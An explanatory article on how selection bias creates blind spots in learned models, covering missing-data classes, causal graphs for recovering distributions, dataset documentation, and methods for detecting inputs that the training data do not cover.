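# Correcting Blind Spots in Learned Models by Using Knowledge of How the Training Data Were Collected

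## How a training set comes to have blind spots

A learned model is a program whose settings a computer has fitted to a set of examples, called the training set. Most fitting methods assume that these examples are representative of the cases the model will later be used on, but they seldom are. For example, hospitals test the patients they suspect of being ill, and banks learn about repayment only from the loans they granted. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias, and survey researchers and economists worried about it long before machine learning existed. Developers can easily miss it because they usually check a model on examples that were selected in the same way as its training set.

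Let x be the inputs, meaning whatever the model receives about a case, and y the outcome it has to predict. The target population is all the cases on which users want the model to work, including any that could not have entered the training data. The selection rule is the process, human or automatic, that determines which cases or outcomes enter the training data. Examples are a doctor's habits in ordering tests and a web crawler's list of sites to skip. Let S equal 1 for a case that enters and 0 for one that does not. The selection probability, P(S=1 | x, y), is the chance that a case with inputs x and outcome y enters, where the bar means "given". E[y | x] is the average outcome over all cases with inputs x, and E[y | x, S=1] is the average over only the selected ones.

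A blind spot is a part of the target population where the model is unreliable because the selection rule left the data sparse, missing or distorted. Whether a training set has one depends on the model's intended use, as Varoquaux (2025) argues about bias in *AI for health*. For example, a model trained on one hospital's records may be reliable for that hospital's patients but not for the whole country.

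### A clinic that tests the sick

Suppose a patient is well in 80% of weeks, with a white blood cell count of 6 (in thousands per microlitre, where roughly 4 to 10 is normal), and ill in the other 20%, with a count of 12. The true mean is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 12 = 7.2. The clinic tests the patient's blood in 5% of well weeks and 60% of ill weeks. Over 1,000 weeks that comes to:

| State | Weeks | Weeks with a test | White cell count |
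|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 800 | 40 | 6 |
| Ill | 200 | 120 | 12 |

The recorded mean is (40 × 6 + 120 × 12) / 160 = 10.5, which is too high by 3.3 even though every entry in the file is accurate.

Real hospital records have the same problem. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and found that the presence of a test order, regardless of the result, was associated with survival for 233 of 272 laboratory tests. Of patients with a normal white cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of patients with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at that hour. Agniel and colleagues point out that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night.

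Clinical records do not always make people look sicker than they are. Data from a hospital in Utrecht allowed a rare check, because its blood analyser counted neutrophils, a type of white cell, whenever any blood test ran, even if no doctor had asked for that count. *Testing bias in clinical databases* (Velthove, Leufkens and colleagues, 2010) compares 567 patients whose doctors had requested the count with 1,439 whose doctors had not. The requested counts averaged 7.4 at admission and the unrequested ones 8.3, the opposite of what the toy clinic would lead one to expect. Heart and circulatory patients accounted for most of the difference. Adjusting the requested counts downward, on the assumption that tested patients are sicker, would have moved them further from the average for all the patients. The comparison includes only hospital patients who were having blood drawn, so it does not show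 how the requested counts differ from those of the healthy public.

*Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (Yang, Shi and Mukherjee, 2026) gives a reason to expect such surprises. A laboratory value is recorded only if the patient visits and is then tested, and each of these decisions can raise or lower the average of the recorded values. Sick people may visit more often, or less often if they have poor access to care.

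### Why held-out records confirm the wrong figure

Machine learning practitioners usually test a model by holding out a random portion of the records, fitting the model on the rest and measuring its errors on the held-out portion. This can show that a model has only memorised its examples, but it can't detect selection bias, since a random fifth of the clinic's 160 records will again average about 10.5.

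Testing on held-out records can even lead a developer to choose the worse model. Suppose one model predicts 10.5 every week and another predicts the true mean, 7.2. On held-out records, the average squared error is 6.75 for the first and 17.64 for the second, so the developer would keep the first. Over all 1,000 weeks, tested and untested, the first model's error is 16.65 and the second's is 5.76.

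A held-out score estimates E[loss | S=1], where the loss is the penalty the developer assigns to an error, but the developer wants E[loss] over the target population. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, showed that certain kinds of selection bias don't affect some learning methods during training. She argued that they always affect evaluation, because evaluation averages over the whole input space and selection changes the distribution of inputs. She concluded that correcting the evaluation matters more than correcting the training.

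A model trained on data from a few sites may perform poorly elsewhere. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a dangerous complication of infection. Its developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems and deployed it across the United States, where critics later faulted it for generalising poorly. Evaluators of AI systems face a similar selection problem. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that conversations often reach a human grader through a complaint or a flag.

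### Thin, absent and distorted data

Data are **thin** where the selection probability is low but above zero. For example, the clinic has only 40 records for 800 well weeks. If the file also records whether the patient was well or ill, the average for well weeks is correct, but noisier than it would be with more tests. More data from the same process does help here, since a hundred times as many weeks would bring 4,000 well-week records.

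This cure works only if the learning method estimates the outcome for each kind of input without relying on how common that kind is. Zadrozny took a standard dataset and made people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. With logistic regression, which models the probability of y given x directly, the gap between results from the biased and unbiased samples shrank as the training set grew. With naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent of each other once the outcome is known, the error on the biased sample went up.

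Data are **absent** where the selection probability is zero. If the clinic had never tested in a well week, its recorded mean would be 12, and another decade of records would add only more ill weeks. A model would still return a number for a well week, but that number would come from the shape of curve the developer chose, because the training set would contain no well weeks.

Data are **distorted** where E[y | x, S=1] differs from E[y | x], so that the recorded cases with inputs x are unlike the unrecorded cases with the same inputs. This is what happens if the clinic's file does not say whether the patient was ill. A little algebra gives the size of the error:

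E[y | x, S=1] − E[y | x] = Cov(y, P(S=1 | x, y) | x) / P(S=1 | x)

The covariance on the right is positive when higher outcomes are more likely to enter the data. For the clinic it is 0.528, and dividing by the overall testing rate of 0.16 gives the error of 3.3. The formula does not include the number of records, so adding more makes the estimate look more precise without correcting this error. With 160 records, the usual 95% interval for the mean runs from about 10.1 to 10.9, and with 16,000 it runs from 10.46 to 10.54. Both intervals exclude the true mean of 7.2.

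Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, named this the Big Data Paradox. In his analysis of survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, a very large sample was about as accurate as a random sample of 400 people, a 99.98% reduction in effective sample size. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys from India in 2021 that estimated the share of adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. One had a median of 25,000 respondents and no probability design, and it missed the benchmark from the country's vaccination portal by 37 percentage points on average. The other, a designed survey with a median of 2,700 respondents, missed by 14 points, which is still a large error but much smaller, with about a tenth of the respondents.

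The kind of blind spot depends on what was recorded as well as on what the clinic did. If the file also showed whether the patient was well or ill at each test, the distortion would disappear, because tested weeks look like untested weeks within each group, though the data would still be thin. If the patient had also kept a diary showing that 80% of all weeks were well, anyone could recover the true mean of 7.2 from the same 160 tests.

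### Three classes of missing data

Rubin (1976) addressed the difference that one column makes in *Inference and Missing Data*, where he asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused values to go missing. An outcome that the selection rule kept out of the data is a missing value, so his classification of missing-data processes applies directly to S.

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when every case has the same chance of entering the data:

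P(S=1 | x, y) = P(S=1)

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the everyday example of a weighing scale whose batteries ran out. Some weights are missing by chance, so the rest are a smaller but fair sample.

Outcomes are *missing at random* when the chance of entering depends on recorded inputs and, once those are known, on nothing about the outcome:

P(S=1 | x, y) = P(S=1 | x)

The name "missing at random" misleads many newcomers, because the chance of being missing may vary enormously from one kind of case to another. "Selection on recorded variables" is a plainer label. Columbia Public Health's *Missing Data and Multiple Imputation* gives the example of a surprise quiz. Pupils with poor attendance score lower and are also more often away on the day. If absence that day was a matter of chance among pupils with similar past attendance, a teacher can use the scores of poor attenders who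 were present to fill in the missing scores of those who were not. The teacher can do this only because the attendance register covers the absent pupils too.

Outcomes are *missing not at random* when the chance of entering still depends on y, or on hidden causes of y, after every recorded input is known:

P(S=1 | x, y) ≠ P(S=1 | x)

This is selection on unrecorded causes. An opinion poll has this problem if people with weaker opinions answer less often. The quiz has it too if some pupils heard a rumour of it and stayed at home because they had not studied.

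Which class applies depends on the selection rule, and the recorded outcomes alone cannot settle it. Imagine a second patient with the same counts of 6 and 12 who is ill in 75% of weeks and whose clinic tests a random 16% of all weeks. If neither patient's file records illness, both files show tests in 16% of weeks, with a quarter of the results at 6 and three quarters at 12. For the second patient, 10.5 is the right answer. No statistical test on the files could show which patient is which, but a visitor who watched the clinic order tests for a morning might be able to tell. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) states more generally that assumptions about why data are missing cannot be tested from the observed data. The one exception it allows is that an analyst who already accepts that outcomes are missing at random can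 test whether they are missing completely at random.

Sometimes a written rule determines which data will be missing. The National Research Council describes a blood-pressure trial whose protocol required moving patients to a separate follow-up if their diastolic pressure exceeded 110 at the week 4 or week 8 visit. Their later readings under the trial regime are missing, and these patients differed from the rest. The outcomes are still missing at random, because whether they are missing depends only on readings the trial recorded.

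Without a protocol, researchers can disagree about whether data are missing at random. Zadrozny argued that this is the case that matters most in practice for classifiers, provided x includes everything the selectors used, such as the facts doctors consult when they choose a treatment. Yang and colleagues doubt that hospital records can meet that condition, since frailty, access to care and a clinician's unwritten hunches affect visits, tests and results together. Their view seems the safer starting point for routine clinical data. In their simulations, adjusting for irregular visits while ignoring which visits led to a test sometimes left more bias than adjusting for nothing.

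### Support and positivity

The support of a dataset is the set of inputs that have a non-zero chance of appearing in it. Positivity is the condition that every kind of case in the target population has a non-zero chance of being selected, or P(S=1 | x) > 0 for every input x the model will receive. Methods that rely on positivity often need a stronger condition. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) requires the probability of observing an outcome to stay above a fixed positive number, since a case with a one-in-a-million chance of being observed is unlikely to appear in a dataset of a few thousand.

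A region of a file can be empty even when positivity holds. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) separates deterministic violations, where a law or a medical contraindication, for example, rules the case out, from stochastic ones, where such cases are possible but few or none turned up. At the toy clinic, where a well patient has a 5% chance of being tested each week, a patient followed for ten well weeks has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never being tested. That patient's file would look the same as one from a clinic that never tests well patients. Following patients for longer would eventually produce tests in well weeks at the toy clinic, but not at the other one.

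Positivity in x can also hold when some outcomes never appear in the data. Analysts of bomber damage in the Second World War could inspect only the aircraft that came back, so aircraft with certain kinds of hit had a selection probability close to zero, however many returning aircraft the analysts examined. Liu and colleagues therefore state their version of the condition, common support, over outcomes as well as inputs.

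A count of records can reveal where data are thin, but not whether a region is empty by chance or because the selection rule excluded it, nor whether the data are distorted. What must someone know about the selection rule to find each kind of blind spot, and how much more must they know to repair it?

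## Writing down how cases entered the data

The search for blind spots starts with the selection rule, because the training set holds only the cases that passed it. Describing the rule means following a case from the world into the training set and writing down every point where the case could have dropped out.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts pneumonia from a patient's age, symptoms and temperature. The label, which is the recorded outcome the model learns from, comes from a radiologist's reading of a chest X-ray. At each stage of data collection, the developer asks who made the decision, what information they used, and whether anyone recorded it.

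| Stage | Who or what decides | On what information | Whether anyone stored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illness develops | A family doctor, who may prescribe antibiotics early | First symptoms | Only at the doctor's practice |
| The hospital records the patient | The patient, who comes in or stays at home | How ill they feel, how far away they live | The address, for those who came |
| A radiologist labels the case | A hospital doctor, who may or may not order an X-ray | Age, symptoms, temperature, a general impression | Everything except the impression |
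| A filter keeps the record | A developer's script | Whether any field is blank | Yes, if the developer kept the script |

What happens at the first stage can change the outcome itself, since early antibiotics may prevent the pneumonia. The other three stages multiply to give the selection probability:

P(S=1 | x, y) = P(recorded | x, y) × P(labelled | recorded, x, y) × P(kept | labelled, x, y)

If none of these factors depends on y once x is known, the outcomes are missing at random. A single factor that does depend on y usually makes this false, and if any factor is zero, there are no data, however large the other factors are. The doctor's impression is one clear problem in this hospital because it affects who gets an X-ray and is correlated with the illness, but is not in x.

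### Records worth keeping

The most useful record is a sampling plan that gives each kind of case a known chance of entering the data. Without one, a decision log should record what the decider knew at the time and which version of the rule applied. Identifiers for annotators and sites let an analyst compare how often different annotators or sites select similar cases. If cases were assigned to them at random, the identifier may serve as an instrument, a variable that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome.

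In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. Their questions cover much of the selection rule: what larger set the data came from, what the sampling probabilities were, who collected the data, whether anyone removed instances, and whether the creators saved the raw data. *Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023), a guide for data from online platforms, adds a question about which groups of users the selection criteria systematically exclude. Gebru and colleagues advise against automating the answers because they want creators to reflect on the collection while they can still change it. They also say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains, so it can't replace logs.

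Outsiders can rarely fill in such a form afterwards. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020), a template for experts to complete for datasets they did not create, omits the questions on preprocessing because the expert would most likely not know the answers. Recording some of this information during collection takes almost no effort. *PRITES* (2025), a framework for web-scraped data, notes that a program can log failed requests and timestamps automatically, while people may have to record other details by hand.

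The most exact description of an automatic filter is its code. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) includes the code that selects its set of programming pages from a web crawl. A page stays if its subject is computer science, software development or mathematics, its type and reasoning level are on fixed lists, and its quality score exceeds 0.01811. These conditions reduce 23.6 billion documents to 274 million, and anyone who has the full set of documents can rerun the code and inspect what it removed.

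The code alone does not show why a page got its score, which depends on the scoring model and its training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that filters based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, keep text that resembles the filtering model's training data. A description of such a filter is incomplete without that training data.

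Developers most often lose two facts: how many cases they considered and why they excluded the ones they did. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026), which reviews research that used an automatic text-scoring service, kept both:

| Step | Papers at start | Papers lost | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 768 | 267 | 216 duplicates, 51 excluded by automation |
| Title and abstract | 501 | 47 | Excluded at this step |
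| Retrieval | 454 | 57 | Full text not retrieved |
| Full text | 397 | 168 | Did not use the service |

That leaves 229 papers. The reasons for exclusion matter because the 168 papers were outside the target population, so losing them does no harm, but the 57 that nobody could retrieve may well belong to it. If the file recorded only "539 excluded", a reader could not tell these two groups apart.

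Keeping the excluded cases also makes mistakes reversible. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) had new readers review all 808 of its excluded records, withholding the original reasons for exclusion so as not to influence them. The readers restored 217 papers, more than a quarter, which raised the collection from 1,298 to 1,515. The practice is less common for training data, but *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large text corpus, publishes its filter thresholds for each source and the sizes before and after filtering. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks biological protocols for errors, can trace individual rows, both excluded and retained.

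### Drawing the selection rule as a graph

Once the stages are written down, a causal graph can show what they imply. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, use graphs with a node for S and arrows into it from everything that affects whether a case enters the data. They ask whether P(y | x) is recoverable, meaning that unlimited selected data would determine it without any assumption about the shape of the relationship between x and y.

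They conclude that P(y | x) can be recovered from the selected data alone if and only if S is independent of y given x. In that case P(y | x) equals P(y | x, S=1), so the developer can fit the model to the selected cases as they are.

One can check this on the graph by tracing every path between S and y, ignoring the direction of the arrows. If a variable on the path has an arrow leaving it along the path, including that variable in x blocks the path. If two arrows on the path point into the same variable, the path is already blocked there, and including that variable or one of its effects in x removes that block. P(y | x) is recoverable when every path is blocked.

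The graph y ← x → S represents a doctor who orders tests based only on recorded symptoms, and x blocks the only path between y and S. In x → y → S, the outcome affects selection, and nothing blocks the arrow from y to S. Bareinboim and colleagues prove by example that no method can succeed in this second case. Let y be 1 in half of all cases, whatever x is, and let cases with y = 1 enter the data with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.2. Then y will be 1 in 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the selected cases. A population in which the true share is 75% and selection does not depend on y produces the same data.

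### A false association among hospital patients

Selection can also create an association between things that are unrelated in the population. Suppose that in a group of 10,000 people, 10% have diabetes and 10% have gallstones, independently of each other, and that either condition can lead to a hospital admission. The graph is diabetes → S ← gallstones, where S = 1 means the hospital admitted the person.

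| Condition | People | Admission rate | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 36% | 36 |
| Diabetes only | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Gallstones only | 900 | 20% | 180 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |

Among admitted patients, 36 of the 216 with diabetes have gallstones (17%), compared with 180 of the 261 without diabetes (69%). A model trained on these records would learn that diabetes strongly protects against gallstones, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. This happens because a patient without diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, which here is usually gallstones. Every record in a dataset of admitted patients has S = 1, so the analyst has conditioned on S, the variable where the two arrows meet, without choosing to.

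The graph shows that a false association is possible, but not how large it is. If the four admission rates were 80%, 20%, 20% and 5%, the share with gallstones would be 31% among admitted patients both with and without diabetes. There would be no false association, but the model would still overstate the risk of gallstones threefold.

Outside data can sometimes repair this. Suppose gallstones lead to admission only through abdominal pain, and that the hospital notes pain for everyone who arrives, admitted or not. Let c be a variable such as pain which, together with x, separates y from S. Bareinboim and colleagues show that

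P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S=1) P(c | x)

The first factor comes from the selected cases and the second from the whole target population. The arrival desk can supply the second factor for everyone who came to the hospital, but not for people who stayed at home. At the toy clinic, the patient's diary supplied the second factor, with illness as c.

A practical reason to keep the inputs of excluded cases is that a developer who deletes the whole row has to get information about the target population from elsewhere. If only the outcome is missing, the file already holds that information for everyone the developer considered. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, represent this situation by adding a separate node R for each partly missing variable to mark whether its value is missing.

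Their example is a school study in which age and gender come from school records but some pupils do not reveal their weight. If older teenagers refuse out of rebelliousness, the arrow into R comes from age. The analyst can then recover the full distribution by taking the obesity rate within each age group and weighting it by that group's share of all pupils. If obese pupils refuse out of embarrassment, the arrow comes from obesity, and Mohan and Pearl show that no algorithm can recover the full distribution, however large the sample.

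Even with an arrow of that kind, the true distribution can sometimes be recovered. Suppose income affects whether people report their income, and work experience affects income but has no other connection with reporting. Among those who report, 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners have long experience, while the figure for all staff is 50%, according to personnel files. The share of high earners h must then satisfy 0.8h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.5, so h is 40%, whatever the response rates were.

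All these results assume that the graph is correct. Bareinboim and colleagues admit that this is a demanding requirement, but argue that any recovery method relies on the same knowledge, explicitly or implicitly.

### Two selection rules that fit the same records

It would be convenient to let the data choose between graphs. Imagine that a town records whether each of 750 residents has a cough, and tests some of them for an infection:

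| Recorded symptom | Tested, infected | Tested, not infected | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 80 | 80 | 140 |
| No cough | 40 | 160 | 250 |

In one model of the testing, infected people had an 80% chance of being tested and uninfected people a 40% chance, whether or not they coughed, so the outcomes are missing not at random. Under this model, 20 of the untested coughers and 10 of the other untested people are infected, which brings the total to 150 infections, or 20% of the town.

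Another model is that testing depended only on the cough, with 53% of coughers and 44% of the others getting a test. Untested people then have the same infection rate as tested people with the same symptom, so the outcomes are missing at random. Half of the 140 untested coughers and a fifth of the 250 untested others are infected, which brings the total to 240 infections, or 32%. Both models reproduce all six numbers in the table exactly, so we can't choose between them by comparing how well they fit.

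Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that this always happens, in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. Their argument splits any fitted model into two factors:

p(observed values, pattern of missingness) × p(missing values | observed values, pattern of missingness)

An analyst can check only the first factor against the data. The second describes values that nobody saw, so the analyst can replace it with one that makes the missing values depend only on the observed ones, without changing the fit. In a table like the town's, this means dividing the untested people in each row in the same proportions as the tested people in that row.

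*On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026) clarifies the drawbacks of the replacement. One way to build the counterpart is to draw the missing values from the original model's distribution for the whole population. This always preserves the fit, but the result is truly missing at random only under an extra condition. The condition fails in the town's first model, where a third of all coughers are infected but half of the tested ones are. Giving a third of the untested coughers the infection would leave them unlike the tested ones. When the condition fails, a true at-random counterpart has to change the population figures, as the town's did from 20% to 32%.

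Molenberghs and colleagues applied their theorem to a survey about Slovenia's plebiscite on independence, taken a month before the vote, in which many people answered "don't know". Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates between 74.1% and 89.2% for the share who would both attend and favour independence. The missing-at-random counterparts of the four models that fitted the data perfectly all gave 89.2%, and the actual result was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using missing at random as the main analysis. It is good evidence for that survey, but it was available only after the plebiscite, and people who don't know how they will vote may be quite unlike patients whom nobody tested.

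The theorem still allows some tests. Mohan and Pearl use a stricter version of missing at random, which requires missingness to be independent of every partly missing variable once the fully recorded ones are known. They show that data can refute this version if at least two variables have missing values, but can never confirm it. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) also finds testable restrictions in some graphs where data are missing not at random. With two yes-or-no variables, either of which may be missing, the observed data have eight free proportions but the graphs it examines have only seven parameters, so some datasets will contradict them.

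Mohan and Pearl's test doesn't help a developer whose inputs are complete and whose single outcome is sometimes missing. The developer then has to determine the class of selection from knowledge of how cases entered the data. In the town, someone would have to ask the testing staff whether they gave priority to people who had been near a known case.

### When "ignorable" is a strong assumption

Knowledge of the selection rule can matter even when the outcomes are missing at random. Linero (2021, *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*) argues that, for flexible models with many inputs, it is often a bad idea to call the selection ignorable and model only the outcome, which is the usual advice in this case.

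A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs about a model's unknown settings before the data arrive. For selection to be ignorable in such an analysis, the outcomes must be missing at random and the prior must also treat the outcome model and the selection model as independent. The second condition looks harmless. Write m(x) for the average outcome given x and e(x) for the selection probability P(S=1 | x). When outcomes are missing at random, the earlier covariance formula becomes, for the overall average,

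E[y | S=1] − E[y] = Cov(m(x), e(x)) / E[e(x)]

If m and e are independent under the prior and there are many inputs, the two functions will almost certainly be close to uncorrelated, much as two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The prior therefore implies a confidence that the selection bias is near zero, which the analyst probably never had. In ridge regression, a linear model that shrinks its coefficients towards zero, the prior variance of the bias falls in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of inputs. With a Gaussian process, a common prior over smooth functions, it can fall exponentially in P. Linero objects that measuring more inputs should not change anyone's belief about how strongly selection favours certain outcomes.

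More data may not correct the belief if the number of inputs grows with the number of cases. Linero simulated the related problem of estimating the effect of an exposure, where we see each person's outcome only at the exposure they received. One setting had 200 cases and 1,000 inputs, and the inputs' effects on the outcome were moderately aligned with their effects on the exposure. In that setting, the 95% intervals from standard ridge regression contained the true effect only 12% of the time.

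Linero's remedy is to let the outcome model depend on the selection model. The simplest way is to estimate e(x), or its equivalent for an exposure, and add it to the outcome model as an input whose coefficient the prior does not shrink. This raised coverage to 95% in the same simulation. For models that use only a few of the available inputs, another option is to force every input that predicts selection into the outcome model.

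The correction can increase error when it isn't needed. When the simulated data contained no such alignment, standard ridge regression had a typical error of 0.08, against 0.11 with the correction. The problem it corrects is also milder when the inputs are few or strongly correlated. In one set of simulations, an uncorrected Gaussian process did well with 5 inputs but failed with 20. Linero still recommends the correction as the default, and the results support this, since applying it unnecessarily added little error and omitting it when it was needed added a great deal. A developer who kept the sampling plan can use the true e(x) instead of estimating it.

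## Finding inputs the training data do not cover

Developers can use a description of the selection rule to decide where to look for blind spots, but few descriptions are complete. They can also search for gaps by comparing the training inputs with the inputs the model will receive. This requires only a sample of unlabelled inputs from the target population, such as the age, symptoms and temperature of everyone who arrives at the hospital.

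### Comparing training inputs with target inputs

One common check is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. The developer mixes equal numbers of training and target inputs, marks each with its source, and fits a model c(x) for the probability that an input x came from the target sample. If p_train and p_target are the densities of the two sets of inputs, then an accurate classifier satisfies

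c(x) / (1 − c(x)) = p_target(x) / p_train(x)

Suppose patients over 80 make up 5 of 1,000 training inputs and 95 of 1,000 target inputs. Then c is 0.95 for them, and they are 19 times as common in the target population as in the training data.

A developer who kept the inputs of the excluded cases can instead estimate the selection probability, by fitting a model that predicts S from x. This measures the same thing, since by Bayes' rule

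p_target(x) / p_train(x) = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x)

If the hospital X-rays 16% of all patients, it X-rays about 0.8% of those over 80 (0.16 / 19). The same ratios can serve as weights for correcting a model, but here they only flag inputs that the training data cover poorly.

The ratio also limits how much a shift in the inputs can raise the model's error rate. If no kind of case is more than M times as common in the target population as in the training data, and outcomes depend on the inputs in the same way in both, the error rate can rise at most M-fold. With M = 19, an error rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 1.9%. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that a classifier need not abstain when such a limit exists.

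Both estimates are only as accurate as the model behind them. Suppose the hospital never X-rays patients over 80 who have no fever. A logistic regression with one term for age and one for fever cannot represent an exclusion that applies only to the combination, so it will estimate a small positive selection probability where the true one is zero. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) similarly warn in *Beyond Perturbations* that a classifier that separates the two samples with a flat boundary can miss a dense cluster of target inputs close to the training data.

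A flexible classifier has the opposite problem when there are many inputs, because small differences add up. Suppose there are 100 independent, normally distributed inputs, and each is 0.3 standard deviations higher on average in the target population. The difference would be hard to see in a plot of any one input, but the best possible classifier would tell the two samples apart 93% of the time. The median target case would be of a kind about 90 times as common in the target population as in the training data. Positivity holds everywhere, yet the check flags a problem almost everywhere, and it would do so even if none of the inputs affected the outcome.

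General-purpose statistical tests do not solve this problem. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that all existing methods for testing whether two distributions over continuous inputs are close require time and sample sizes that grow exponentially with the number of input variables.

### Distance to the nearest training case

Ecologists face this problem when they fit models to field samples and then predict for whole continents, including places where nobody took samples. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, cite a global map of soil nematodes that covers central Africa without any training data from there. They propose marking the "area of applicability", the part of a map where a model's average error should match its cross-validation error, which is measured on portions of the training data held out in turn.

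Their method scales every input to the same spread and multiplies it by its importance in the fitted model. For each new location, it then finds the distance to the nearest training case and divides this by the average distance between training cases to get a dissimilarity index. In their illustration, the nearest case is 2.46 away and the average is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. To set a threshold, they compute the index for each training case, measuring the distance to the nearest case outside its own held-out portion, and take the 95th percentile. Any location above the threshold is outside the area.

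Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile after 972 simulated mapping tasks in Europe, with 19 climate variables as inputs. At that threshold, the error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by only 0.002 on average. In one task with 50 sampling points, the cross-validation error was 0.08, the true error inside the area was 0.07 and the error outside it was 0.38. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Disagreement between the trees, which mappers often treat as a measure of uncertainty, did not follow the pattern of the true errors, whereas the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with them.

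The area an error estimate applies to depends on how the developer holds out data. In another simulation, the training cases came in 50 tight clusters. Holding out random cases gave an estimated error of 0.021, because each held-out case closely resembled cases in the training set, while holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. Each estimate was roughly right for its own area (the true errors were 0.024 and 0.043), but the lower one applied to a considerably smaller area. A developer who reports an error rate therefore has to say which inputs it applies to.

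Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that a single isolated training case makes everything around it look covered. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) therefore adds a count of the training cases within the threshold distance. They also note that replacing an input by its logarithm would greatly change the area counted as covered, but not a random forest's predictions. Their simulated outcomes were clear functions of the inputs, so most of the error came from missing coverage. With noisier outcomes, the index would track the error less closely.

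Distance also becomes less informative as the number of inputs grows. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases with independent, normally distributed inputs. The nearest training case to a typical new case is only about 3% as far away as the average one when there are two inputs, but about 94% as far away when there are 1,000. This makes it hard for the index to distinguish covered cases from uncovered ones. Weighting inputs by importance helps because it shrinks the irrelevant ones, but Meyer and Pebesma acknowledge that they have no formal statistical argument for this weighting.

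### What counts as covered

Thirty yes-or-no inputs have over a billion possible combinations, so almost every case a model is given is absent from its training data. A model can predict such cases correctly only if the outcome depends on the inputs in some regular way. Whether the data cover an input therefore depends on what the developer is willing to assume about that relationship.

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and outcomes are negative below some unknown cut-off and positive above it. The training data contain negatives up to 0.4 and positives from 0.6. Every input below 0.4 must then be negative and every input above 0.6 positive, even where there are no training cases. Only the outcomes between 0.4 and 0.6 are unknown. If 2% of target inputs fall in this gap, a classifier with its cut-off anywhere in the gap has an error rate of at most 2%.

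The developer can estimate this 2% share without any target outcomes. If 20 of 1,000 unlabelled target inputs fall in the gap, the 95% interval for the true share is about 1.3% to 3.1%.

A weaker assumption is that the positives form an interval, which may have an upper end. If the training positives run from 0.6 to 0.9, inputs above 0.9 are now undecided too. If 30% of target inputs lie there, the limit on the error rises from 2% to 32%, although neither the data nor the model has changed. If the developer assumes nothing, every unseen input is undecided and there is no useful limit.

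*Learning to Test* (2026) proves a result of this kind for systems whose behaviour unfolds over time. If enough of the deployment inputs lie outside the support of the training data, two systems can behave identically on every input within that support while only one meets the requirement in deployment. A test that uses only inputs within the support and wrongly fails the good system 5% of the time will fail the bad one no more than 5% of the time.

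The threshold example also shows why a coverage check can raise a false alarm. If every target input lay above 0.95, where there are no training cases, a classifier could easily separate the training and target samples, and the distances would be large. But under the threshold assumption, the model would make no errors there.

### Learners that can reject the target sample

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, turn this idea into a general framework. A learner, meaning an algorithm that produces a classifier, receives labelled training cases and unlabelled inputs from the target population. The developer chooses a class of functions, such as thresholds, that should contain the true function f, along with a tolerated error ε and a small failure probability δ. The learner must either reject or accept and return a classifier h, subject to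 two conditions:

- **Soundness.** With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, then h(x) differs from f(x) for at most a share ε of target inputs.
- **Completeness.** If the training and target inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Completeness rules out a learner that rejects everything. For thresholds, the learner can count the target inputs that fall in the gap and reject if there are too many. This requires no assumption about the distribution of target inputs, and the learner can accept a large shift if it avoids the gap. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* strengthens completeness by requiring the learner to accept even when the two distributions are merely close.

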